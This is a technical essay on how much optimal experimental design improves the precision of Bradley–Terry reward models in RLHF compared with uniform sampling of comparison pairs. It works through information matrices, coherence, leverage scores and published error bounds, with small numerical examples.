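# How much optimal design improves reward error bounds over uniform sampling of comparisons

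## The estimation problem and the two ways of choosing comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators label pairs of responses to a prompt by marking the one they prefer. Developers use these labels to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Each label takes money and an annotator's time, so a developer with many candidate pairs can get labels for only some of them.

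Comparisons are usually chosen at random. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that most practical implementations draw prompts uniformly from a pool. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) describe the next step in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, in which the initial model writes several completions for each prompt and labellers compare two of them picked at random. If every prompt has the same number of candidate pairs, this is equivalent to drawing pairs uniformly. Optimal design, a classical branch of statistics, instead computes beforehand what share of the labels each pair should receive to make the fitted rewards as precise as possible. How much this improves precision depends on how people's answers relate to the rewards.

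### A linear reward and the Bradley–Terry model

Let φ(x, y) be a feature vector, a list of d numbers that describes response y to prompt x. In practice it is often the representation that a pretrained language model computes just before its last layer. Its length is 768 for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3 (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The linear assumption is that the true reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, r(x, y) = θ*ᵀφ(x, y), with an unknown weight vector θ*. This is simpler than what happens in practice, because the theory holds φ fixed and learns only the last layer, whereas the developers of InstructGPT could keep training φ while they fitted the reward (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*).

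For two responses to the same prompt, the pair-feature vector is z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), and the difference in reward is zᵀθ*. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns this difference into a probability:

P(annotator prefers y₁) = σ(zᵀθ*), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

A difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

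The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to every reward does not change any probability, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level. Comparisons also cannot determine θ along any direction that changes no reward difference, as Liu and colleagues note. For example, if the two responses in every pair have the same value for some feature, the labels carry no information about its weight. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by requiring the weights to sum to zero. Below, the pair-feature vectors in the pool are assumed to span all d dimensions, which makes θ* identifiable.

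### What one label contributes

The standard way to estimate θ* is maximum likelihood: take the θ under which the observed answers are most probable. With yᵢ = 1 if the annotator preferred the first response in comparison i, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise, the quantity to maximise is

ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(zᵢᵀθ) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−zᵢᵀθ) ].

This is logistic regression on the vectors zᵢ without an intercept. The function is concave, so ordinary numerical methods find its maximum, θ̂.

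Differentiating once gives Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(zᵢᵀθ)) zᵢ, a sum of prediction errors, each multiplied by its pair-feature vector. Differentiating again gives −Σᵢ σ′(zᵢᵀθ) zᵢzᵢᵀ, and the answers yᵢ have dropped out. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses the same fact to equate the Fisher information with the negative second derivative. Fisher information is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true parameter: the sharper the peak, the more closely the data pin θ* down. One label on pair z therefore adds

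σ′(zᵀθ*) z zᵀ

to it, whichever way the annotator answers. Since σ′ = σ(1 − σ), the scalar in front is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no answer with probability p.

The matrix zzᵀ is large when the two responses lie far apart in feature space, and p(1 − p) is large when the annotator is about equally likely to prefer either one. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) illustrates the second factor with chess, where a match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. Scheid and colleagues point out that, because of the first factor, even comparing the two best responses to a prompt can be nearly useless for estimation if their features almost coincide.

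The variance of an estimated reward difference follows from a short expansion. Let I be the sum of the contributions σ′(zᵢᵀθ*) zᵢzᵢᵀ over all n labels. The first derivative is zero at θ̂. Expanding it around θ* and keeping the linear term gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ I⁻¹ Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ.

The sum on the right has mean zero and covariance I, so θ̂ − θ* has covariance I⁻¹ I I⁻¹ = I⁻¹. For any pair z, then,

Var(zᵀθ̂) ≈ zᵀ I⁻¹ z.

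The approximation is good for large n. The proved bounds for finite n need more work, but they rest on the same matrix.

### Separating the geometry from the answers

I depends on θ*, which nobody knows before collecting labels. The usual remedy is to split off the part that depends on the features alone. A design π is a probability distribution over the L pairs in the pool, and π(l) is the share of the n labels that goes to pair l. Its pair-feature covariance is

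V(π) = Σₗ π(l) zₗzₗᵀ.

Under uniform sampling every share is 1/L, and the matrix is Σ = (1/L) Σₗ zₗzₗᵀ.

The function σ′ has its maximum, 1/4, at zero. Let κ, the logistic factor, be the largest value of 1/σ′ over the pool and the allowed parameters. Then σ′ lies between 1/κ and 1/4 for every pair, and I lies between nV(π)/κ and nV(π)/4, in the sense that subtracting the smaller matrix from the larger leaves no negative eigenvalue. Inverting reverses the order:

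4 · zᵀV(π)⁻¹z / n ≤ zᵀI⁻¹z ≤ κ · zᵀV(π)⁻¹z / n.

The width of this bracket depends on how lopsided the answers can be. The quantity 1/σ′(u) = 2 + eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ is 4 at a reward difference of 0, about 9.5 at a difference of 2 and about 57 at a difference of 4. Scheid and colleagues assume that θ* and all feature vectors have length at most 1, so reward differences stay within 2 and κ is at most about 9.5. Zhu and colleagues allow feature vectors of length up to L (here a length, not the number of pairs) and weights of length up to B. Their constant γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)) corresponds to 1/κ. But the difference of two vectors of length L can have length 2L, so the safer exponent is 2LB, which they use in a later theorem. With either exponent, κ grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

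The bracket also limits how well V(π) can compare two designs. Suppose zᵀV⁻¹z is twice as large under uniform sampling as under some other design. The true ratio of the variances could then be anywhere from 2 · 4/κ to 2 · κ/4. With κ = 9.5, that range is 0.84 to 4.75, and a ratio below 1 would mean that uniform sampling has the lower variance.

### Fixing the labels in advance, or adapting to the answers

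Uniform sampling chooses pairs without features or computation, while a fixed design uses the features but not the annotators' answers. For a fixed design, the developer computes z for every pair in the pool, solves an optimisation problem for the sampling proportions π, sends pairs to annotators in those proportions, and fits θ̂ once all the labels are in. The developer may send the same pair to annotators several times, because each answer is a new draw from the same distribution.

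The optimisation problem depends on what the developer wants to be precise. Shen and colleagues set out the classical options. D-optimality maximises the determinant of the information matrix, A-optimality minimises the trace of its inverse, and G-optimality minimises the largest variance of a prediction. Applied to V(π), the last of these minimises

g(π) = maxₗ zₗᵀV(π)⁻¹zₗ,

the worst-pair variance factor. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem the G-optimal and D-optimal designs coincide, and the smallest attainable g is exactly d. The ratio of g under uniform sampling to d is the coherence of the pool, which measures how far uniform sampling falls short on this criterion.

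In linear regression, where people would report a noisy score instead of a preference, a fixed design does as well as one that adapts to the answers, because the information in an observation is xxᵀ divided by the noise variance, which does not depend on the unknown parameter. *Gone Fishing* (2021) notes that, for this reason, selecting in several batches brings no advantage in the Bayesian version. With preferences, the information also includes the factor σ′(zᵀθ*), so the best design depends on the parameter that the labels are meant to reveal. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, replace the unknown factor with a lower bound and optimise V(π), which introduces a constant into their error bounds. Shen and colleagues estimate each p from the current model and use the estimate in the information matrix.

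Das and colleagues use a fully adaptive rule. After every answer, their algorithm refits θ̂, recomputes the information matrix I at the new estimate, and sends out the prompt and pair with the largest zᵀI⁻¹z (with a small multiple of the identity added to I). An adaptive rule can avoid questions whose answers it already predicts with near certainty, but the developer must wait for annotators between rounds. Scheid and colleagues consider feedback after every label unrealistic and suggest batches as a compromise. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses batches of 50 for the same reason. It is unclear whether adapting to the answers helps. That paper says a D-optimal design stalled late because it did not use the labels, but Mukherjee and colleagues tried a more adaptive version of their own design and saw no benefit on pairs.

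### What counts as error

A design that does well on one measure of error can do poorly on another, and published results use at least four.

Worst-pair error is the largest value of (zᵀ(θ̂ − θ*))² over the pool, and g(π)/n controls it up to the logistic factor. It suits a developer who wants to avoid a large error on any comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues choose it because a small error on every list of responses brings every estimated ranking closer to the true one. They also measure ranking loss, which counts the wrongly ordered pairs.

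Average error is the mean of the same squared differences over the pool. It equals (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*), and it suits a reward model that will be used on pairs much like those in the pool. Errors on rare kinds of pairs hardly affect it. Mukherjee and colleagues mention it as an alternative but leave it for future work, and *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) bounds a related quantity, the squared error summed over all pairs of items. Zhu and colleagues bound the average over the pairs that annotators labelled. This is close to the pool average when sampling is uniform and n is large, but under an optimal design it weights pairs by the design, so the same inequality bounds a different quantity.

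Parameter error is the squared distance ‖θ̂ − θ*‖². It matters when the reward model will score responses unlike any in the pool, since the squared error on any pair-feature vector w is at most ‖w‖² times the parameter error. It is also the most sensitive to directions the pool barely covers. Under uniform sampling, one of its terms scales as 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

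Simple regret is the true reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted model ranks first instead of the best candidate, measured on the prompt where this loss is largest. Scheid and colleagues prefer it to cumulative measures because showing annotators two bad responses harms no one, so only the quality of the final model matters. They also choose not to measure how often the model finds the single best response, since two responses can have nearly equal rewards. Das and colleagues use the same worst-case quantity, whereas Zhu and colleagues average the loss over prompts.

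Worst-pair error limits simple regret. Let z be the features of the best response minus those of the chosen one. The fitted model ranked the chosen response first, so zᵀθ̂ ≤ 0, and the regret zᵀθ* is at most zᵀ(θ* − θ̂). If the pool contains all pairs for each prompt, this difference is at most the square root of the worst-pair error. Low regret does not imply low worst-pair error, because a model that estimates a true difference of 3 as 9 has a squared error of 36 on that pair and still picks the right response.

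### Ten labels on three pairs

Let d = 2 and let the pool contain three pairs: A with z = (1, 0), B with z = (½, 0) and C with z = (0, 1). A and B give information about the first weight, though B gives less, and only C gives information about the second. Suppose first that θ* = (0, 0), so the two answers are equally likely and σ′ = 1/4 for every pair.

An almost even split gives four labels to A and three each to B and C. The information matrix is diagonal, with entries (4 + 3 · ¼)/4 = 1.19 and 3/4 = 0.75. The variance is 1/1.19 = 0.84 for A, a quarter of that for B, and 1/0.75 = 1.33 for C. The D-optimal design gives half the labels to A and half to C.

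| Labels on A, B, C | Variance for A | Variance for B | Variance for C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 5, 0, 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The design lowers the largest variance by 40%. The estimate for B also improves slightly, although B gets no labels, because a label on A gives four times as much information as a label on B about the same weight.

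Now let θ* = (0, 3). Annotators choose the same response in pair C about 95 times in 100, and 1/σ′ for that pair is 22.1. The figures for A and B don't change, but the variance for C rises to 7.4 under the even split and 4.4 under the design. The design still lowers the variance for C by the same factor, but it is no longer the best division, since two labels on A and eight on C would bring the largest variance down to 2.8. Finding that division requires some knowledge of θ*. Unlike a fixed design, an adaptive rule can get this knowledge from the first answers.

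Ten labels are too few for these formulas to be accurate. With five labels on C, there is a 78% chance that all five agree. If they do, the likelihood keeps rising as the second weight goes to infinity, so no finite estimate maximises it. With a thousand labels in the same proportions, the variances are a hundredth of those above and the approximation is sound. Proofs that must hold for moderate n include a step to keep the estimate finite. Zhu and colleagues restrict θ to a ball of radius B, while Scheid and colleagues subtract a penalty λ‖θ‖²/2 from the log-likelihood and then project the estimate into the unit ball.

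## Upper bounds proved for uniform sampling and for an optimal design

The formula zᵀI⁻¹z approximates the variance of an estimated reward difference when n is large. Published theorems instead bound the error at a stated n, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small, such as 0.05. In their proofs, the distance of θ̂ from θ* is multiplied by a measure of how well the labelled pairs cover the worst pair in the pool. The distance has the same bound for every fixed way of choosing pairs, so the error bounds for uniform sampling and an optimal design differ only in the coverage measure.

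### The error of the fitted weights

Let Σₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ be the covariance of the pairs that annotators labelled, and let Δ = θ̂ − θ* be the error of the fitted weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that if Σₙ is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ

ΔᵀΣₙΔ ≤ C κ² (d + log(1/δ)) / n,

where C is a numerical constant that they do not compute. The left side is the squared error of the estimated reward difference, averaged over the labelled pairs. Statisticians call such a bound self-normalised, because the labelled pairs set the scale on which it measures the error. A large error in a direction with few labels adds little to the left side.

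The proof starts from the curvature of the likelihood. Let F(θ) = −ℓ(θ)/n, which θ̂ minimises. Since σ′ is at least 1/κ, the second derivative of F is at least Σₙ/κ, and therefore

F(θ̂) ≥ F(θ*) + ∇F(θ*)ᵀΔ + ΔᵀΣₙΔ/(2κ).

But F(θ̂) ≤ F(θ*), which leaves ΔᵀΣₙΔ/(2κ) ≤ −∇F(θ*)ᵀΔ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most the square root of ∇F(θ*)ᵀΣₙ⁻¹∇F(θ*) times the square root of ΔᵀΣₙΔ. Dividing and squaring gives

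ΔᵀΣₙΔ ≤ 4κ² · ∇F(θ*)ᵀ Σₙ⁻¹ ∇F(θ*).

The gradient at θ* is −(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ, where each yᵢ − pᵢ is noise with mean zero. The quadratic form on the right is 1/n times the squared length of the projection of the noise vector (y₁ − p₁, …, yₙ − pₙ) onto the d-dimensional space of predictions that a linear reward can produce on the labelled pairs. Each noise term has variance at most 1/4, so the expected value of the quadratic form is at most d/(4n). A concentration inequality turns this into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, which adds the log(1/δ) term.

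The factor κ² is larger than necessary for large n, where the variance formula gives only κ. The proof assumes both the smallest possible curvature and the largest possible noise for every pair, although a pair with low curvature also has low noise. With κ = 9.5, κ² is about 90.

This bound requires a linear reward. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' bound has an additional term proportional to the largest second derivative of the reward, and collecting more labels does not reduce it. They leave open how to remove this term. Liu and colleagues note that optimal designs for deep networks rely on a local approximation to the reward, and that researchers have not fully studied how good that approximation is.

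### From the weights to the worst pair under uniform sampling

A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz gives, for any pair z,

(zᵀΔ)² ≤ zᵀΣₙ⁻¹z · ΔᵀΣₙΔ.

Suppose for now that n is large enough for Σₙ to be at least half of Σ in every direction. Then zᵀΣₙ⁻¹z ≤ 2zᵀΣ⁻¹z. The largest eigenvalue of Σ⁻¹ is 1/λ_min, so if R is the length of the longest pair-feature vector in the pool, zᵀΣ⁻¹z is at most R²/λ_min. Putting the pieces together,

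worst-pair error ≤ 2C κ² · (R²/λ_min) · (d + log(1/δ)) / n.

The ratio R²/λ_min is at least d. The trace of Σ equals the average of ‖z‖² over the pool, so it is at most R². It also equals the sum of the d eigenvalues of Σ, so it is at least dλ_min. Hence dλ_min ≤ R². Equality requires ‖z‖ = R for every pair and all eigenvalues to be equal, which means that the pool covers all directions equally.

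A small λ_min is not a bad sign on its own, because its upper bound falls as the number of features d grows. If every response has a feature vector of length at most 1, R is at most 2 and λ_min is at most 4/d, which is about 0.0052 for the 768 features of the small GPT-2.

R²/λ_min can also be far larger than the quantity it replaces, g under uniform sampling. In the earlier example with the three pairs (1, 0), (½, 0) and (0, 1), Σ has diagonal entries 5/12 and 1/3, and both R²/λ_min and g equal 3. If the developer records the second feature in units ten times as large, the last pair becomes (0, 0.1). The maximum likelihood estimate of the second weight becomes ten times as large, so every estimated reward difference stays the same. g also stays the same, but R²/λ_min rises to 300. A bound stated with λ_min can thus make uniform sampling look a hundred times worse because of a choice of units.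 The tighter version keeps g, which equals μd by the definition of coherence.

### How many uniform draws are enough

The step from Σₙ to Σ needs a minimum number of labels. The matrix Chernoff inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent random matrices, supplies one. Rescale each pair to Σ^(−1/2)z, so that the average of the rescaled outer products is the identity and no rescaled vector has squared length above g. The inequality then gives a probability of at most d · exp(−n/(8g)) that Σₙ falls below Σ/2 in some direction. It is enough to have

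n ≥ 8 g log(d/δ), with g taken under uniform sampling.

For d = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is about 6,100 labels if the pool is perfectly even and 61,000 if its coherence is 10.

The constant 8 is larger than necessary, but n must grow with g. If one pair is the only source of information about some direction, zᵀΣ⁻¹z equals L for that pair, and n uniform draws miss it with probability close to e^(−n/L). Drawing it at least once with 95% probability takes about 3L labels. The logarithm of d is also necessary. In a pool of 100 pairs at right angles to each other, uniform sampling has the best possible g, yet random drawing takes 519 labels on average before every pair has come up. A developer who can collect at least one label per pair avoids this by labelling all pairs equally often instead of drawing at random.

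### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

An optimal design replaces the value of g under uniform sampling with d, the smallest value any design can reach. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a design reaches d exactly when it maximises the determinant of V(π). Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem from single vectors to lists of responses, and their proof shows why the smallest value is d.

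No design π can make g(π) smaller than d. The average of the quantities zₗᵀV(π)⁻¹zₗ, weighted by the shares π(l), is the trace of V(π)⁻¹V(π). This product is the d × d identity matrix, so the average is d, and g(π) is at least the average because it is the largest of the quantities.

The design that maximises the logarithm of the determinant of V(π) reaches d. This logarithm is concave in the shares, and moving a little weight towards pair l changes it at the rate zₗᵀV(π)⁻¹zₗ − d. At the maximum, no such move can increase it, so zₗᵀV(π)⁻¹zₗ is at most d for every pair in the pool, including unlabelled pairs, and exactly d for every pair that receives labels. In the three-pair example, the design that splits the labels equally between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives both a value of 2, while the unlabelled pair (½, 0) has a value of 0.5.

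Some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs, however large the pool is. This is because the symmetric d × d matrices form a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2. If an optimal design uses more pairs than that, their matrices zzᵀ are linearly dependent, so the developer can shift weight among the pairs without changing V(π) until one pair's weight reaches zero. That pair drops out, and the developer can repeat the process until at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs remain.

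The developer has to convert the shares into whole numbers of labels. Mukherjee and colleagues note that rounding each nπ(l) up adds at most d(d + 1)/2 labels. That is up to 5,050 extra labels at d = 100, about half of a 10,000-label budget, and up to 295,296 at d = 768, more than many preference datasets contain. Optimal designs often use fewer pairs than the maximum, but the guarantee is weak unless n is large compared with d².

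The published algorithms differ from the procedures their proofs analyze. Mukherjee and colleagues' algorithm draws pairs at random from π, while their lemma assumes that each pair gets exactly nπ(l) labels. Handling random draws requires the covariance argument from the previous subsection, now with g = d. It shows that about 8d log(d/δ) labels are enough to keep the loss within a factor of 2.

Scheid and colleagues give pair l nπ(l) labels, rounded up. They compute π with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which starts from equal shares, finds the pair with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z, moves weight to it, and repeats until g is close enough to d. Each step shrinks the other shares but normally leaves them above zero. Rounding up would then send every pair in the pool to annotators at least once, which defeats the purpose of selecting pairs, so an implementation has to discard the tiny shares before rounding.

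### Rates of d/n, d log(L)/n and d²/n

The value g = d leads to different error rates depending on what a bound has to cover. Papers quote all of these rates, so it is easy to compare two designs using bounds that cover different things.

For one pair chosen before the labels arrive, the variance of the estimated reward difference is at most d/n, up to the logistic factor. This follows from setting g = d in the variance formula.

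Bounding the error for every pair in a finite pool adds a logarithm to the bound. In linear regression, Mukherjee and colleagues show that the error in a given direction z exceeds √(2 log(1/δ) · zᵀΣₙ⁻¹z/n) with probability at most δ. Applying this to L pairs and both signs, with δ/(2L) in place of δ, bounds all the squared errors at once by 2d log(2L/δ)/n.

The rate d²/n comes from the self-normalised bound, which places θ* in an ellipsoid around θ̂ with a squared radius of order d/n. Cauchy–Schwarz multiplies this by zᵀΣₙ⁻¹z, which contributes another factor of d. The result covers every direction, including infinitely many pairs, but it allows for all of θ̂'s error falling in the worst direction for z. For a pair chosen in advance, with the even coverage of an optimal design, only about 1/d of the error falls in that direction on average.

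| What the bound covers | Optimal design | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Variance for one pair | d/n | μd/n |
| Squared error for all L pairs | d log(L/δ)/n | μd log(L/δ)/n |
| Squared error through the ellipsoid | d(d + log(1/δ))/n | μd(d + log(1/δ))/n |

The table leaves out numerical constants and powers of κ, and it assumes enough uniform draws for Σₙ to be close to Σ. In every row, the bound for uniform sampling is μ times the bound for the optimal design, where μ is the coherence. Entries from different rows are not comparable. For example, with d = 100 and a perfectly even pool, the optimal design gives no improvement, yet the uniform bound in the last row is about 100 times the optimal-design variance in the first.

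For many pools, the choice of bound matters more than the choice of design. The ellipsoid constant that Mukherjee and colleagues prove for ratings is 16d + 8 log(1/δ). With d = 100, a million pairs and δ = 0.05, it gives a bound of 162,000/n on the squared error, while the finite-pool bound is 3,500/n, about 46 times smaller. The ellipsoid bound is smaller only when the pool size is exponential in d.

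A proof of the finite-pool rate for preferences must also bound a remainder, because the logistic estimate is only approximately linear in the noise, while the regression estimate is exactly linear. The theorems below for preferences use the ellipsoid argument instead.

### Where the published theorems fall

Mukherjee and colleagues prove two upper bounds on worst-case error under an optimal design. Theorem 3 covers ratings, where an annotator scores each response in a list, and bounds the error by (d² + d log(1/δ))/n up to a constant. They remark that a finite pool would improve this to d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Theorem 5 covers rankings of K responses, and its bound has the same form multiplied by K⁶.

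K⁶ is 64 for pairs and 15,625 for lists of five. Most of this factor is probably an artefact. K⁴ comes from the ranking bound of Zhu and colleagues, which they think is loose, and K² comes from rescaling the covariance. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound without the K⁴ for a cruder estimator that splits each ranking into separate pairs. That estimator has the larger variance of the two when n is large, so the K⁴ is unlikely to reflect the true difficulty of learning from rankings.

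Mukherjee and colleagues say that the bounds in Theorem 5 do not involve the logistic factor κ because all vectors lie in the unit ball. That makes κ a constant, but its effect on the bound is still large. The ranking theorem they use divides by the square of e^(−4) when feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, which multiplies the bound by about 3,000. The pairwise lemma would multiply it by 91.

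Mukherjee and colleagues' bounds on ranking loss are weaker for rankings than for ratings because the proof for rankings goes through the ellipsoid. With ratings, the probability of ranking two responses in the wrong order when their rewards differ by D is at most of the form exp(−cD²n/d), which becomes small once n is well above d/D². With rankings, the exponent contains an additional +d, so the bound is below 1 only when n exceeds a multiple of d²/D². They do not prove matching lower bounds for either kind of feedback, and they say only that they believe their design is near optimal.

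Scheid and colleagues bound simple regret, which is at most the square root of the worst-pair error. Their Theorem 1 assumes at least d² labels and a design whose g is within a factor 1 + ε of d. It bounds the regret by order d/√n times the square root of a logarithm in n. Squaring this gives d²/n up to the logarithm, so the theorem belongs in the ellipsoid row of the table. They also prove a lower bound that scales as d/√n for a worst-case pool.

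The logarithm in n is avoidable. It comes from an inequality that Scheid and colleagues take from work on adaptive sampling. Their design is fixed in advance, so they could instead use the pairwise lemma of Zhu and colleagues, which has no such term.

They do not state a bound for uniform sampling, but one follows from their proof. The proof's bound on the fitted weights holds for any fixed set of comparisons, and only the final step uses the design. Setting g = μd in that step gives a regret bound for uniform sampling that is √μ times the bound for the optimal design. If the coherence μ is 100, the bound on squared error is 100 times as large, but the bound on regret is only 10 times as large.

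### The constants at realistic label counts

Corollary 1 of Scheid and colleagues gives every constant explicitly, so it is possible to compute what the theory guarantees. With a design that has g at most 1.5d, the regret is with probability 1 − δ at most

30 √(d/n) · [ √(2 log(1/δ) + d log((1 + 4n)/d^(1−1/d))) + 1/√d ].

The 30 is the product of 10, 2 and 1.5. The factor of 10 comes from σ′ being at least 0.1 on the range of reward differences that the paper allows. Projecting the estimate into the unit ball contributes the factor of 2, and using an approximate design contributes the factor of 1.5.

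For d = 100 and δ = 0.05, the smallest budget that the theorem allows is n = 10,000. At that budget, √(d/n) is 0.1 and the bracket is 24.8, so the bound is 30 × 0.1 × 24.8 ≈ 74. But the regret can never exceed 2, because the paper's assumptions limit reward differences to 2. The corollary's version for expected regret gives a bound of 75.5.

The table below compares the corollary with a rough estimate for a pool of a million pairs, from 10,000 prompts with 15 responses each. The estimate uses the large-n variance, which is at most κd/n with κ = 9.5, and a normal approximation that covers all pairs at once with 95% probability.

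| Labels n | Bound from Corollary 1 | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 28 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.8 | 0.18 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.058 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.2 | 0.018 |

At d = 100, the corollary's bound first drops below 2 at about 32 million labels. Scheid and colleagues say that datasets usually have between 1,000 and 100,000 labelled comparisons, so the bound is vacuous for every dataset of ordinary size. The rough estimate reaches 2 at about 8,000 labels. This estimate is unproved and still assumes the worst logistic factor for every pair, but it suggests the proved bound overstates the number of labels needed by a factor in the thousands.

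A more careful calculation would remove part of this excess. The approximate design should contribute a factor of √1.5 instead of 1.5, which lowers 74 to about 61, and an exactly optimal design would lower it to 50. Most of the remaining excess comes from the ellipsoid, the logarithm in n and the crude treatment of κ, none of which depends on whether the developer samples uniformly or by design.

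When the same proof covers both methods, the constants therefore cancel, leaving only the coherence μ. If μ = 10, the leading terms of the bounds agree when uniform sampling gets ten times as many labels as the optimal design. This compares how the guarantees scale and does not predict the error of either method. It also does not prove that uniform sampling needs ten times the labels, because its actual error may be much further below its bound than the design's error is below its own.

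## The exact size of the gap for a given pool

For a given pool, a developer can compute the gap between the two methods instead of comparing bounds. If every answer has the same noise variance and the labels fall exactly in the proportions π, the variance of an estimated reward difference is zᵀV(π)⁻¹z/n times the noise variance. Below, "the linear calculation" means this formula with a noise variance of 1. It is exact for annotators who give numerical scores. For preferences, the variance is about four times as large when n is large and all reward differences are close to zero.

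### Leverage and coherence

The leverage of pair l is

hₗ = zₗᵀ(LΣ)⁻¹zₗ,

where LΣ is the sum of zzᵀ over all L pairs in the pool. Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression*, give an equivalent definition: hₗ is the largest value, over all weight vectors θ, of (zₗᵀθ)² divided by the sum of (zₖᵀθ)² over the pool. It is therefore the largest share of the pool's total squared reward difference that a single pair can account for under any linear reward. A pair has high leverage if it differs from the rest of the pool in some direction, and low leverage if many other pairs resemble it.

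A share cannot exceed 1, so every leverage lies between 0 and 1. The leverages add up to the trace of (LΣ)⁻¹(LΣ), which is d, so their average is d/L. Coherence is the largest leverage divided by this average:

μ = (L/d) · maxₗ hₗ.

The largest leverage is at least the average, so μ is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when all pairs have the same leverage. Since no leverage exceeds 1, μ is at most L/d. It reaches L/d when some pair's vector is not a linear combination of the others, which makes that pair the only source of information about some direction. The term "coherence" comes from work on filling in missing matrix entries. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) defines it for an r-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space, where it has the corresponding range of 1 to n/r.

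Under uniform sampling, g is L times the largest leverage, or μd, while under an optimal design it is d. In the linear calculation, uniform sampling therefore has exactly μ times the lowest attainable worst-pair variance and needs μ times as many labels to match the optimal design. In the example with pairs (1, 0), (½, 0) and (0, 1), the leverages are 0.8, 0.2 and 1, so μ is 1.5 and uniform sampling needs 50% more labels.

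With preferences, this ratio lies between 4μ/κ and μκ/4 because of the logistic factor. If μ is above κ/4 (about 2.4 when κ = 9.5), the design has the smaller worst-pair variance for large n, whatever θ* is. If μ is below κ/4, we may not be able to tell from the features alone which method does better.

### Computing coherence before buying labels

The developer needs only the feature vectors and two passes over the pool. The first pass adds up zzᵀ to obtain Σ. The developer then factors Σ as RᵀR, where R is triangular, which makes it quick to solve Rᵀu = z for each pair in the second pass. The squared length of u is zᵀΣ⁻¹z, and the largest of these values, divided by d, is μ. For a million pairs with 768 features, this takes about a trillion multiplications, or a few minutes at most on an ordinary computer. Using a random subset of the pool instead is risky because it can easily miss the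 pair with the highest leverage.

If μ is close to 1, the developer can stop there, because in the linear calculation no design can reduce the worst-pair variance by more than a factor of μ. If μ is large, the list of leverages shows which pairs make it large.

The same list gives a simple alternative to an optimal design: leverage-score sampling, a standard method in active regression, which draws pair l with probability hₗ/d. In the three-pair example, the shares are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and g is 2.35, compared with 3 for uniform sampling and 2 for the optimal design. A classical algorithm for the D-optimal design produces these same shares after its first step. It starts from equal shares and repeatedly multiplies each one by the current value of zᵀV⁻¹z/d.

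### A small eigenvalue without a gap

The eigenvalue bound on the worst-pair variance factor, R²/λ_min, can be large when uniform sampling is already optimal (here R is again the length of the longest pair-feature vector). Let the pool contain the four pairs (±1, ±0.01). Σ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.0001, so λ_min is 0.0001 and the bound is 10,001. But for every pair in the pool,

zᵀΣ⁻¹z = 1²/1 + 0.01²/0.0001 = 2.

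This equals d, so μ is 1 and uniform sampling is optimal. The eigenvalue bound is too large by a factor of about 5,000.

The labels determine the second weight poorly, with a variance 10,000 times that of the first. But every reward difference in the pool multiplies the second weight by only 0.01, which divides its variance by 10,000. A different design would not improve the estimate of the second weight, because the second component has the same square in every pair, so the second diagonal entry of V(π) is 0.0001 for any π. Uniform sampling is therefore optimal in this pool even for parameter error, the measure most sensitive to a small eigenvalue.

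An optimal design helps when only a few pairs contain a direction, because it can move labels to those pairs. Suppose that 9,999 pairs are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1). The diagonal entries of Σ are then 0.9999 and 0.0001, almost the same as for the pool (±1, ±0.01), yet μ is 5,000. The eigenvalues of Σ are not enough to tell the two pools apart, because they depend only on the average squared component in each direction and not on how it is spread across the pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues use only the smallest eigenvalue to argue against uniform sampling. Their conclusion is right for their example, where a single list contains the critical feature, but the same argument would also apply to the pool (±1, ±0.01), where an optimal design does no better than uniform sampling.

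As in the three-pair example, the choice of units changes λ_min but not μ. The same holds for every invertible linear change of features. If the developer replaces each z with Az, for an invertible matrix A, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and

(Az)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Az) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z.

Measuring the second feature in units a hundredth as large changes the pool from (±1, ±0.01) to (±1, ±1) and lowers the eigenvalue bound from 10,001 to 2. Rescaling the features by A = Σ^(−1/2) makes λ_min equal to 1 and the squared length of the longest pair equal to μd, so the bound equals g exactly. Therefore, μd is the smallest eigenvalue bound that any linear change of features can produce.

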